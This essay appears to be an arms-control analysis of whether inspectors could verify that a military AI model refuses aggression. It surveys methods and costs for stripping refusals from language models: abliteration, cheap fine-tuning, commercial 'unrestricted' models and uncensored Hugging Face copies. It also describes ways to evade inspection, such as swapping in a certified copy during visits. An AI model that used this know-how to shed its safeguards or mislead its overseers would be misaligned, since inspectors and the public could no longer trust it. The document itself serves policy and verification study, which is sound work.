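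Some methods would make this easier still. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes a technique that concentrates dangerous knowledge in a small group of weights during training, so that the developer can delete them before release. One training run then yields two models, one with the dangerous knowledge and one without. This helps a company that has both trusted and untrusted customers, but an inspector would need to know where the model with the dangerous knowledge went.

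### Missing knowledge and trained refusal

Filtering is the best-supported defence described here. It works by keeping knowledge out of a model. This makes it poorly suited to restraining aggression, because a military planner needs much the same knowledge for defence as for attack.

Evidence so far suggests that removing training text that shows compliance with harmful requests, or hostility in general, does not make a model's restraint more durable. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that Maini and colleagues had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that they were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones. They also cite results in which filtered models became easier to manipulate through prompts. Casper and colleagues likewise report in their review that filtering out a whole scientific or technical field can give lasting protection,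 but filtering for a tendency such as toxicity or refusal does not.

O'Brien and colleagues speculate that this is because scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents, so a model that never saw them has little to reconstruct it from. They suggest that a model can pick up a tendency to comply or refuse from almost anything, because the tendency doesn't depend on particular facts. This explanation fits the fine-tuning results well. Training on 305 million tokens did not fully teach a model the field it was missing, but researchers have removed refusals with 51 examples, since that requires changing what the model does with knowledge it already has.

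The difference also affects what an inspector can test. If a model is supposed to lack an ability, the inspector can try to teach that ability to a copy, and failure after a long and competent attempt is good evidence that the ability is missing. If the model has a restraint instead, the same test would most likely remove it, and the inspector would learn only that the state could remove it too.

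These results do not rule out a durable restraint. The filtering studies used fairly small models and did not test a restraint on military aggression. A developer could try mixing examples of lawful and unlawful orders into pre-training, as the SmolLM2 experiments did with other safety material. But that method is not yet proven to resist fine-tuning, and the developer may itself want to be able to remove the restraint.

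### Abilities a military model could do without

A defence ministry does not need its models to know everything, which is a good reply to the argument from military knowledge. A model that plans supply routes and air defence has no use for methods of making a virus more infectious, and most states have renounced biological weapons by treaty. The parties could agree to leave that subject out of their military models. An inspector could then certify that a model is unable to help with such weapons. This finding would be much more useful than a record of refusals, because routine updates would not restore the ability and deliberate retraining would take real effort.

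This seems right, and an agreement limited to such subjects might be worth making, but only if the subject can be separated from what the military needs. Biology is a fairly good case, since the strong filter removed much of it and left general ability intact, although a military medical service would be worse off without it. Narrower exclusions look less promising. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that filtering niche scientific topics gives no durable protection, and Wallace and colleagues found one attempt at filtering ineffective in gpt-oss. Moonshot's experience with hacking shows that much of an ability can survive when the general skill behind it remains.

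It is also hard to name knowledge that is needed for an invasion but not for a defence. Detailed information about a neighbour's ports and roads might qualify, but a country that expects an attack from that neighbour has good reasons to hold it, and the operators could give the model a map anyway. The inspector would also need to know that the filtered model was the only one, since an earlier, unfiltered model would still have the excluded knowledge.

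## Removals outside the laboratory, including a military model

Researchers remove safeguards to test how well they hold, but other people do it because they want a model that answers requests it would otherwise refuse. Some of these people give their altered models away, and at least one company sells access to its own. Another company, EdgeRunner AI, has removed most of the refusals from a model it built for soldiers, and this case is the most relevant to an arms inspector.

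### EdgeRunner's military model

EdgeRunner measures refusals with 221 questions written by US Army veterans, chiefly one who had served 20 years in the Special Forces. FitzGerald and colleagues asked for questions that soldiers often have and that a model would probably refuse, so a model that refuses nearly all of them may still answer most of what a soldier asks. Across the 31 public models they tested, refusal rates ranged from 26 percent for DeepSeek R1 to 98 percent for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Claude 4.5 Opus refused 45 percent and GPT-5.2 refused 95 percent.

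xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast refused 42 percent of the questions with its step-by-step reasoning off and 83 percent with it on. An operator can change modes without any fine-tuning, so a certificate would have to record the mode as well as the model.

The company's own model, EdgeRunner 20B, is a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b trained further for military work. That training hardly affected its refusals: the original and the military version each answered only 3.0 percent of the questions. In TamperBench, harmless fine-tuning usually weakened refusal, and one model can't outweigh those averages. But EdgeRunner 20B shows that an update, even one about military subjects, doesn't always weaken a restraint.

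FitzGerald and colleagues then abliterated the military model, using an automatic search that tried thousands of versions of the edit. They gave 24 of the resulting models ten tests of military knowledge and seven general tests. The table shows some of the results. The losses are relative, so a loss of 14.3 percent would lower a score of 50 percent to about 43 percent.

| Veterans' questions answered | Average change, military tests | Average change, general tests |
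|---|---|---|
| 3.0% (before the edit) | none | none |
| 50.2% | −1.1% | −1.5% |
| 69.5% | −2.0% | −2.3% |
| 79.6% | −4.8% | −3.0% |
| 88.2% | −7.1% | −3.8% |
| 93.1% | −14.3% | −5.6% |
| 82.7% (strongest edit) | −34.2% | −10.3% |

In the main result, the edited model answered 69.5 percent of the questions, more than any of the public models, and its scores on military tasks fell by an average of 2 percent. It still refused 29 percent of the questions and deflected 1.5 percent. Stronger edits removed more refusals but damaged performance much more, and the most strongly edited model answered fewer questions than some milder versions. The researchers read the wrong answers of a heavily edited model and found that its reasoning was as long as usual but wrong more often.

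The 14.3 percent loss may overstate the damage. The three largest losses, between 20 and 28 percent, were on tests that no military expert had reviewed, covering human resources, the C-130 transport plane and ground maintenance. On the other seven, which experts wrote or checked, the average loss was about 10 percent. The company keeps its military tests private for national security reasons and lets only US military members and civil servants ask for an audit, so most outsiders cannot check either figure.

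FitzGerald and colleagues consider abliteration a stopgap. They think the losses that come with answer rates in the high 90s are unacceptable, and recommend putting a military model through complete post-training without the safety data that teaches it to refuse soldiers. They work for a company that sells military AI, which benefits from a finding that customers need a purpose-built model instead of a free edit. But the advice makes sense even to a reader who distrusts their figures, because a developer with a base model has no reason to teach refusals and then damage the model by removing them.

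This advice is a bigger problem for an inspector than the edit itself, because a state that followed it would never put the restraint into the model it meant to use. An edited military model at least begins as a model that refuses, so an inspector can ask what happened to it.

FitzGerald and colleagues would leave out only the behaviour that stops soldiers from carrying out a mission, and keep other safeguards, such as refusals to reveal personal information. A state could leave out a restraint on aggression in the same way, by choosing which examples go into post-training. That looks easier than removing one kind of refusal from a finished model, which nobody in the studies of refusal directions managed to do cleanly.

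### Altered copies for anyone to download

Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, hosts thousands of models altered to remove their refusals. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 in July 2026 with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". The article, published on 11 November in the newsletter Transformer, reports that Hugging Face had taken down one model marketed for cyberattacks but that many altered models remained.

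A count of tags shows that removal is common, but it is a rough measure of how many models have lost their refusals. A publisher can upload several versions of one altered model, leave the tag off, or apply it to a model that has hardly changed. Han and Takahashi compared versions of a small Llama model on safety tests and found that labels can be misleading. The version labelled as abliterated had lost very little of its safety score, while another, whose name does not mention removal, scored 14.2 points below the original, and a third scored 6.2 points above it. They chose these models from a survey of Hugging Face in which four small base models had about 2,700 tagged derivatives. That is too many to test by hand, and people who download them mostly have to rely on the publisher's description.

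FitzGerald and colleagues tested a public abliterated copy of Google's Gemma 3 12B. It answered 96 percent of the veterans' questions, compared with 42 percent for the original. But its scores on seven general tests fell by an average of 12 percent, and on difficult science questions by 28 percent. Arditi and colleagues measured much smaller losses when they developed the method, so the damage seems to depend a good deal on the model and how it is edited.

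In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that studies how terrorists use technology, published a pilot test in which it sent requests for help with terrorism to 27 models and graded nearly 2,500 responses. Across all the models, 57 percent of the responses were full refusals. Two of the models were public copies with their safety training removed, and they complied with 89 and 100 percent of the requests. Each request was a single question with no second attempt, so a persistent user would probably get the ordinary models to comply more often. Two altered models are a small sample, but the requests were for help with plainly unlawful attacks, which the veterans' questions were not.

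### Removal as a commercial service

Customers can also rent an altered model instead of downloading and running one. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) reports that Abliteration, a Palo Alto company named after the technique, was founded in 2025. On 31 August 2026 it launched a version of GLM-5.3 without the usual refusals. The Chinese company Z.ai had released the original open-weight model that same month. A state that trains its own model could start sooner because it wouldn't have to wait for a release. *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its 'Unrestricted AI'* (Wright, 2026) reported a cheaper product in October.

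The company says its edit changes nothing else, including the model's reasoning and coding. FitzGerald and colleagues' results give reason to doubt this, because every edit that removed most of their model's refusals also reduced its abilities somewhat. The loss may be small in a well-made edit of a larger model, but a buyer who needs the model to plan reliably would want to see measurements.

Abliteration advertises to the defence industry. Its page *AI for defense and government contractors with mission-critical workflows* is dated 7 April 2026, several months before the GLM-5.3 version. The home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, lists defence and government work alongside computer security and research. Neither page shows that a defence contractor has bought the service. On a third page, *Customer-Controlled AI Access for Authorized Government Missions*, the company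 says it has registered as a vendor to the US government and offers trials with non-sensitive data, but it names no agency that has taken one.

That page gives more detail on where the company thinks a restraint belongs. Its example is a request for code to control an autonomous military vehicle. An ordinary supplier's model refuses, while Abliteration's model complies because the agency's policy allows it. The customer writes the policy as a set of rules, and separate software uses them to allow, refuse or change each request, or pass it to a person. Most of the restraint is therefore in a file that the customer edits, and very little is in the model itself. An inspector who tested the whole system would get refusals wherever the file required them, but the agency could rewrite the file later that day.

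The same software logs which policy version and which model handled each request. These records could be more useful to an inspector than anything a downloaded model leaves behind, but the customer controls them.

Removal doesn't have to be complete. A spokesperson told Wright that the company's models won't produce text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. Wright doesn't say whether the model refuses or a filter blocks the text. If the model refuses, a small company has removed most refusals and kept a few, which is roughly what a military would want. If a filter blocks the text, the case shows only that an operator can remove a model's refusals and then add back the limits it wants.

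SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports the company's defence of its product, that people who protect computer systems need to reproduce what attackers do. It also quotes a safety expert, Andrew Yoon, who expects people to use such models for harm. Both could easily be right, but the fact that the business is open and apparently legal matters more for arms control. Wright found no US federal policy that requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models, so an American agency that bought an altered model, or altered its own, would not be breaking any such rule.

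### From lawful questions to unlawful orders

The veterans' questions are all legitimate, but a restraint on aggression would have to hold when a commander with authority over the system orders something unlawful. None of the removals described above was tested on such an order, so any argument about how far the results carry over has to rest on what the tests have in common with that situation.

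One result suggests that they carry over fairly well. FitzGerald and colleagues found their edit using lists of ordinary harmful and harmless requests with no military content, yet it removed most of the refusals of military questions. Refusing to help a criminal and refusing to help a soldier therefore seem to depend on some of the same mechanisms in this model. The altered models in the terrorism pilot, which helped with nearly everything, also suggest that the effect carries over. The military refusals may even have been weaker than the ordinary ones. The version that refused 29 percent of the veterans' questions still refused 57 percent of the ordinary harmful requests, although the two counts may not be strictly comparable.

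The case against is that these models seem to refuse largely because of how a request sounds. A question about explosives sounds dangerous whoever asks it, which is presumably why so many models refused the veterans. An order to load four ships by Thursday doesn't sound dangerous, and its wording is the same whether the ships will reinforce an island or invade one. To refuse the order when it serves an invasion, a model would have to work out who is attacking whom and whether any law permits it, perhaps from documents it read hours earlier. A disposition to refuse on those grounds might depend on much more of the model than a reaction to alarming words does, and removing one direction might leave part of it in place.

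This is a reasonable objection to treating the 69.5 percent figure as a forecast. It is a weaker reason to trust a certificate, because a restraint that depends on the facts of a conflict also depends on whoever supplies them. A defence ministry chooses every map, intelligence report and legal opinion that its planning model reads. If it told the model that the neighbour had attacked first, even a model with a sound restraint would help. In the terrorism pilot, compliance rose from 17 to 42 percent when the stated reason for a request was research instead of an intention to cause harm, with nothing else changed. Most of those models had their ordinary safety training. A ministry that can get help with a false briefing does not need to change the weights, and an inspector who compared them with a certified copy would find them identical.

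The evidence is thinnest for models that act as agents, carrying out a long task with tools instead of answering one question. Partial removal could matter much more there than in a quiz. Suppose a task had 20 steps, each as likely to meet a refusal as one of the veterans' questions, and one refusal ended the task. A model that answers 69.5 percent would finish about one attempt in 1,400:

0.695²⁰ ≈ 0.0007

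At 93.1 percent, it would finish about 24 percent of attempts. Real tasks would go far better, since most steps in a logistics plan are very different from questions chosen to provoke refusals, and an operator can reword a step or try again. The calculation is useful only as a warning that a success rate for single answers is weak evidence of how a model would perform on a campaign plan. It also suggests why an operator might pay for further fine-tuning, or start again from a base model, even though a quick edit would be enough for someone who only asks questions.

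Models with their safety training intact provide little reassurance about agents either. In the terrorism pilot, they refused about 80 percent of questions about explosives but complied with about two thirds of requests about operational security, planning by agents and autonomous operations. The pilot used single questions about such work and did not have the models carry it out. In the war games that Fujimoto and Benz review, models with their safety training in place sometimes escalated without being asked.

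A better test would give a model pairs of staff exercises with the same ships, roads and deadlines, differing only in which side had started the war. If an intact model helped with one and refused the other, it would have the restraint that a treaty requires. Repeating the test after an edit would show how much of that restraint was left. The second result would mean little without the first, because a model that treats both exercises alike has no such restraint to remove.

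### Suppliers that say no

There is some documentary evidence that a state would want to remove a restraint, at least for refusals in general. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a document in which the US Defense Department asks OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". The document is part of an expansion of an agreement worth up to 200 million dollars over two years. The department asked for fewer refusals of military commands, and nothing Biddle reports suggests that it wanted help with unlawful ones.

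The parties dispute whether the phrase was ever binding. OpenAI says it rejected the wording and the signed contract omits it. The government's lawyer first confirmed to The Intercept that the document was the final version, but retracted this hours later, after the outlet had contacted OpenAI. Either way, the department asked for the wording, and if OpenAI's account is right, the supplier refused.

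Early in 2026 another supplier, Anthropic, demanded assurances that the government would not use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by barring federal agencies and contractors from doing business with it, according to German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*. A company can keep its limits, but it can't make the government accept them, because the government can buy elsewhere.

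A state can also use weights that no supplier controls. Meta (2025) says that dozens of organisations use its Llama models to build tools for the US military and intelligence agencies, and that partners are bringing them to the armed forces' highly sensitive networks. Researchers have altered Llama models more often than any others, so the laboratory results apply to a family of models that a major military already uses. Meta has no obvious way to see what anyone does to the models on those networks.

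### Retesting, dissent and secrecy

A ministry that has the weights must still follow its own procedures. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, as revised in 2023, requires realistic testing before use and further testing after changes, to check that critical safety features still work. In a cautious bureaucracy, such a rule could delay an altered model by months and leave records that many people had read. But the directive covers weapon systems, so it probably would not apply to a model that drafts plans for staff officers.

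Retesting would also do little to protect a restraint that the ministry had decided to remove, because testers check whether a system does what the ministry wants. EdgeRunner's tests count each refusal as a failure, so the altered model passes and the restrained one doesn't. Question-and-answer tests don't take much work either. FitzGerald and colleagues put 24 versions of one model through 17 of them. Trials with ships and aircraft would take much longer, but a state would have to do those for any new planning system, restrained or not.

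Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes staff objections as a difficulty for AI developers whose employees joined to work on AI and not on defence projects. Its example is the letter in which Google employees asked the company to cancel Project Maven, a system for detecting vehicles and other objects in drone footage, arguing that Google "should not be in the business of war". A ministry that needed hundreds of such people to remove a restraint might well fail to keep the removal secret.

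Removal needs far fewer people. Volkov's fine-tuning took minutes, and abliteration takes less computing. A ministry could choose a handful of engineers who already agree with the policy and hold security clearances. Such engineers exist, since twenty people put their names to EdgeRunner's paper on eliminating refusals. They would also need little money. Lermen and colleagues spent under 200 dollars to remove a large model's refusals, a millionth of the ceiling on the OpenAI agreement. A state's money, chips and expertise are more useful for repairing the damage removal does to a model, or for training a model that never had the restraint.

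States differ more in secrecy than in money or skill. The Intercept obtained the Pentagon's request through a lawsuit under the US freedom of information law and published it in September 2026, seven months after the two sides signed a related document. Much of the released text was blacked out. Such lawsuits are a slow check on governments, but many states have no such law and no outlet that could sue. A treaty that relied on leaks and lawsuits would constrain open governments more than closed ones, and the open governments would know this when they decided whether to sign.

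A removal is harder to keep secret inside the ministry if officers use the model every day. An engineer can alter the model alone, but planners who had seen it refuse an order last year would notice when it stopped refusing. If such orders are given only on the eve of a war, the officers would have no earlier refusals to compare with, and the people planning the attack would be the first to learn that the restraint was gone.

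## Calculating how long a certificate holds

An officer who notices that the model has stopped refusing may tell someone, but the warning helps only if it reaches the other parties before the state has gained what it wanted. Arms control has long had a standard for timely warning. In Senate hearings on the INF treaty, which banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles, the American negotiator Paul Nitze said that effective verification would detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, quotes the definition, and Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, applies it to AI. Mittelsteadt assumes that a state with enough will and money can deceive any inspector, so a method is useful if it exposes the deception soon enough.

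### Nitze's standard as an inequality

For a restraint stored in a model's weights, the standard becomes a comparison of times:

detection delay + response time < removal time + installation time

Removal time and the detection delay both start when the state begins work. Removal time is how long its engineers need to stop the model refusing, and installation time is how long they then need to put the altered model into service. The detection delay lasts until another party knows what has happened. The response time is how long that party then takes to cancel the advantage, for example by putting its own forces on alert. If the state starts as soon as the inspector leaves, the certificate holds for the removal time plus the installation time.

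Suppose inspectors come every 30 days, or 720 hours, removing the safety training takes ten hours, and installing the altered model takes 24. The ten hours come from an experiment that Yong and colleagues reported in April 2026 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. According to Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, an expert needed about ten hours and less than 500 dollars of computing to cut the model's refusals on a standard list of harmful requests from 100 to 5 percent, and the model kept nearly all its abilities. The 24 hours for installation are a guess. Copying the file takes minutes, so most of that time would go to testing, and a ministry might take weeks if it followed its own retesting rules.

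On these figures, the altered model is in service 34 hours after the inspector leaves, and the next visit is another 686 hours away. The certificate covers at most the first 34 of the 720 hours between visits, less than 5 percent of the time, even if the other parties can respond instantly.

The parties can't respond to a violation instantly. The Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* quotes a warning that democratic governments might have serious political difficulty reacting to a violation they had detected, and argues that the United States had failed to react effectively to Soviet violations since 1961. In the example, the restraint takes 34 hours to remove and replace, so if a response takes one day, inspectors would have to come more often than every ten hours. If a response takes a week, no schedule of visits is frequent enough. To keep monthly visits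 and allow a week for the response, the parties would need a restraint that took more than 888 hours, or 37 days, to remove and replace.

The inequality is arguably too strict, because it counts only the time until the altered model enters service, and a state gains nothing from the model until it uses it. An invasion takes weeks to plan and more weeks to assemble. If 60 days passed between installation and attack, an inspector who found the altered model on a monthly visit would still leave enough time for a response that takes a week. Nitze's standard allows for this extra time, because it concerns denying the benefit of a violation. But a cyberattack or a missile strike may need only an afternoon of planning. And before a large invasion, the other side would probably see the troops gathering on satellite images, so its warning would depend little on the certificate.

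### Estimating the computing

Ten hours is one team's experience with one model. A common rule of thumb gives a rough figure for others:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For every token, the model performs about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Training takes about four more per weight to work out how the weights should change. A model with 70 billion weights that trains on 320,000 tokens, which might be 1,000 examples of 320 tokens each, therefore needs

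6 × (70 × 10⁹) × 320,000 ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) rates the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, at 989 trillion operations a second. Chips rarely reach their rated speed in training. At 400 trillion operations a second, about 40 percent of the rating, one chip finishes the run in just under six minutes. Training only an adapter would save up to a third of the arithmetic.

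Volkov's runs on a 70-billion-parameter model took 30 to 45 minutes on one GPU, five to eight times the estimate, but they probably used more text. At the assumed speed, a run of that length could process 1.7 to 2.6 million tokens. For the smaller of Volkov's two sets of examples, that would be 340 to 510 tokens per example, an ordinary length for a question and its answer. The rule also predicts that time grows in proportion to the number of weights, so the 70-billion model should take 8.75 times as long as the 8-billion one. It took nine times as long with Volkov's standard method but 30 times as long with the faster methods, so the rule is reliable only for order-of-magnitude estimates.

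The best evidence of resistance to retraining comes from O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which had 6.9 billion weights and which they attacked with about 300 million tokens:

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

That is nearly nine hours on one chip at the same speed. The actual runs took O'Brien and colleagues about 17 hours on two H200s, a later Nvidia chip. That is about 34 chip-hours, or four times the estimate, presumably because a research group has little reason to tune a run that finishes within a day. They found no published attack on a model of at least a billion weights that used as many steps or as many different examples as theirs.

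Nine hours and 34 hours are both lower bounds on how long the protection lasts against that attack, because the filtered models had not fully caught up when the training ended. They also concern restoring missing knowledge, which is harder than removing refusal. If somebody did build a restraint that held for as many tokens in a model with 70 billion weights, removing it would take about 90 hours on one chip, or 11 on a machine with eight. At the efficiency of the actual runs, the eight-chip machine would need about two days. With a day for installation, the certificate would then cover three days of the month.

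### Memory and very large models

For the largest models, computation is no longer the main difficulty. The model card for *Kimi K2.5* lists one trillion weights, but only 32 billion of them are used to process any one token, and the amount of computation depends on that smaller number. By the rule of thumb, training on 320,000 tokens would take about 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. That is less than half the figure for an ordinary model with 70 billion weights, and one chip could do it in under three minutes.

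But one chip could not do it, because all trillion weights have to be in memory. Any of them may be used to compute the next token. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per weight, Kimi K2.5 requires 13 such chips before any training starts, and the 1.56 terabytes that Forkast gives for Kimi K3 require 20. Full fine-tuning takes much more memory, because the training program also stores several running figures for each weight. A common allowance is 16 bytes per weight in total, or 200 chips for a trillion weights. Training an adapter instead avoids most of the extra memory.

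The arithmetic therefore took up very little of Yong and colleagues' ten hours. Preparing the data, spreading the model over many chips and checking the results probably took longer. Their 500-dollar budget fits this explanation. At the roughly 3.30 dollars per GPU-hour that Volkov paid, it rents about 15 chips for ten hours, close to the number needed to hold the weights. A state that already runs such a model needs only somewhat more memory to train an adapter.

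### Compute thresholds and hidden chips

Most proposed agreements on advanced AI regulate the amount of computing used in training. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) collects thresholds from several proposals. The lowest, from Miotti and Wasil, is 10²¹ FLOP, and the campaign group PauseAI proposes 10²⁵. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ to identify general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. A draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which is meant to stop anyone building superintelligent AI, would monitor training above 10²² FLOP and ban post-training above 10²³ and any new training run above 10²⁴.

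The table compares some of these limits with the removal estimates, assuming every chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The figure for gpt-oss-120b is Scher and colleagues' estimate.

| Task or limit | FLOP | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning 70 billion weights on 320,000 tokens | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | 6 minutes on one chip |
| O'Brien and colleagues' attack on a filtered model | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 9 hours on one chip |
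| Lowest threshold, from Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | 29 days on one chip |
| Monitoring starts, Scher and colleagues | 10²² | 289 days on one chip |
| Ban on post-training, Scher and colleagues | 10²³ | 181 days on 16 chips |
| Ban on new training, Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 3 days on 10,000 chips |
| Training gpt-oss-120b from scratch | 5 × 10²⁴ | 14 days on 10,000 chips |

The six-minute run falls below the lowest threshold by a factor of more than 7,000, and below the limit specific to post-training by a factor of more than 700,000. The designers chose these thresholds to catch developers making more powerful models, so this comparison is not a criticism of them.

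Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) counts the computing behind a fine-tuned model as the original model's total plus whatever the fine-tuning added, so a model that was over a limit before the alteration would still be over it afterwards, however small the alteration. Under such a legal rule, removing a restraint without permission could be a breach, but it would be no easier to detect, because the chips would still run for only six extra minutes.

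Lowering the threshold would not help either. A model answering questions performs about two operations per weight for each token, so the six-minute run takes as much arithmetic as 960,000 tokens of ordinary use. A thousand officers each requesting a page-and-a-half memo would use about that much in a morning. An inspector who measured only total computing could not tell whether it had been used to write memos or to remove the safety training.

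Scher and colleagues also propose a limit on hardware, which comes closer. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or more than the 1,280 gigabytes of memory they contain, outside a monitored facility. Kimi K3 would not fit within that limit, but Kimi K2.5 would at one byte per weight, and a model with 70 billion weights needs only one or two chips. The limit also depends on knowing where the chips are.

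*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how small a hidden facility must be for outsiders to be unable to find it. It measures size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same work. At 10,000, a data centre draws about ten megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd on so small a building. At 1,000, it can use the air-cooled units found on hospitals and supermarkets. At 100, it fits into a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside. The paper cites an automatic classifier of satellite images that found every data centre above ten megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

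Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection becomes much less reliable below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that a state which actively conceals its chips might hide even 10,000 to 100,000. Ownership records are incomplete enough to allow this. Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

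They caution that the figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may do better. But removing safety training takes between one and about 20 chips, so the agencies would have to find facilities hundreds or thousands of times smaller. A state may not need hidden chips, since the chips it openly runs its model on are enough.

Hidden chips matter more if developers find a way to build a restraint into a model so deeply that the only way to remove it is to train a new one. A cluster of 10,000 chips, at the edge of what outsiders can reliably detect, could repeat the training of gpt-oss-120b in about two weeks, well within a month between visits. Repeating a 10²⁶ FLOP training run would take the same cluster 289 days. For a model that large, a deep restraint could keep a certificate valid for most of a year, provided the state had no earlier version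 to go back to.

### Earlier copies and borrowed refusals

A state that trained its own model probably still has the base model, and can use it to finish an unrestrained version before the first inspector arrives. The removal time is then zero, so the certificate holds only for as long as the state needs to load a file and, if it is cautious, test the model again. At ten gigabits a second, a moderate speed inside a data centre, even Kimi K3 takes about 21 minutes to copy.

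Nitze faced the same worry about missiles. *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* reports his testimony that no verification regime could guarantee that the Soviet Union had hidden none. He answered that a hidden force would be costly and risky to maintain and would grow steadily less reliable, because the Soviets could not flight-test it. A stored file doesn't deteriorate, and engineers can test it indoors on a few chips. It does go out of date as newer models appear and the other side buys new radars, but a state can avoid most of that by applying each update to both versions.

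A copy of a model on an ally's servers would be much harder to find than missiles, and even missiles have escaped notice. Before the INF treaty took effect, the Soviet Union transferred shorter-range SS-23 missiles, 72 by Hafemeister's count, to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, none of which was a party to the treaty. The United States first learned of them in early 1990, when East Germany announced that it was eliminating its own.

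The worked example also assumed that the inspector's next visit would expose the alteration, but it might not, because refusal is about as easy to restore as to remove. With a day's notice, a state that had kept the certified file could run that model during the inspection and switch back to the altered one that evening. Monthly visits would then put no upper limit on the detection delay, because the inspector would always find a model that refused.

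The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has encountered a similar trick. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary lists borrowing material from another facility to replace diverted material during an inspection as a method of concealment. But the state needs actual plutonium or uranium to do this, and the lending facility is short until the material is returned, whereas a file can be copied without removing the original.

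### Bomb material and missile targets

The IAEA plans its inspections around much the same comparison of times. Its "conversion time" is the time a state would need to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. According to the IAEA's 2001 glossary, the time allowed for detecting a diversion should roughly match the conversion time, at least in states where the agency has not yet ruled out undeclared material. The agency uses this guideline to set its timeliness goals, which help determine how often inspectors visit.

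| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as pure compounds, such as oxides | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times assume that the state has already built every facility it needs, tested the process and made the bomb's other components. An AI inspector should be equally pessimistic and assume that the state already has the engineers, training examples and chips it needs.

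For metal, the agency's goal is three or four times as long as the conversion time, so the agency tolerates some gap. If removal and installation take 34 hours, the month between inspections of a model would be about 21 times as long as the time available. If the state only has to load a file, which takes 21 minutes, the factor is about 2,000. Nuclear inspectors can also weigh what is left. If someone diverts eight kilograms of plutonium, the amount the agency treats as potentially enough for a bomb, the store will be eight kilograms short. Inspectors can't detect a copied model this way, because the original stays in place.

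A closer precedent is a promise about missile software. In the *Moscow Declaration* (1994), printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that their countries would stop aiming strategic nuclear missiles at targets by 30 May of that year. The Federation of American Scientists' summary, *Mutual Detargeting*, explains that the United States removed all targeting information from three types of missile. The older Minuteman III, whose computer needed a constant setting, received targets in the open ocean. The warheads and rockets were unchanged, and operators could restore the targets in seconds to minutes.

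In *Strategic Detargeting*, published in The Moscow Times, the defence journalist Pavel Felgenhauer noted that neither side had let outside observers confirm the new settings. He thought Russia had probably had very little to change, because its missiles seemed to receive their targets with the launch order. *Russian nuclear missile de-targeting and the presidential narrative* (Waller, 1997) quotes General Igor Sergeyev, the head of Russia's missile forces, who told American television in January 1995 that he could retarget and launch most of the missiles within minutes.

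A promise that a military model will refuse aggression has the same weakness as the detargeting pledge, since the capability stays in place and only a setting changes. It is somewhat better because an inspector can at least question the model and see what it does. But the pledge was a political gesture between governments on good terms, and neither had to rely on the other's settings for its defence.

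### What a certificate is still good for

According to the Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge*, detargeting still had defenders, who valued it as a symbol of better relations and argued that a missile launched by accident would not hit a strategic target. One can defend a certificate in a similar way. It fails Nitze's standard, which requires verification to stop a determined cheat from gaining an advantage, but it may be useful to states that are undecided, careless or honest.

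Deterrence is the most familiar of these uses. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* argues that the ability to detect and respond to violations discourages them. Mittelsteadt makes discouraging violations a second goal of verification, one a method can serve even if it cannot guarantee timely detection, because a government that is unsure whether it will be caught may decide not to try. The IAEA's 2022 glossary calls deterrence essentially impossible to quantify, but says it is likely to be greater where detection is better.

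Unannounced visits at random times would deter more than a fixed schedule. If they came once a month on average, the chance of one falling within the first 34 hours would still be under 5 percent. But a state that kept the altered model in service for three months would have a 95 percent chance of at least one visit:

1 − e⁻³ ≈ 0.95

The state would therefore risk little by altering a model just before an attack, but a great deal by using an altered model through a long period of planning. This holds only if the inspectors can test the model the planners use and give less notice than the time the state needs to reload the certified file, which may be 20 minutes.

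Discovering an altered planning model could also reveal what a government intends. When Secretary of State James Baker repeated Nitze's definition to the Senate in 1992, he added that verification should enable the United States to detect patterns of marginal violations, even ones that posed no immediate risk. An altered planning model might be such a violation. The alteration does no damage by itself, but somebody ordered it, and the government should have to explain why it removed a restraint on aggression from its planning software.

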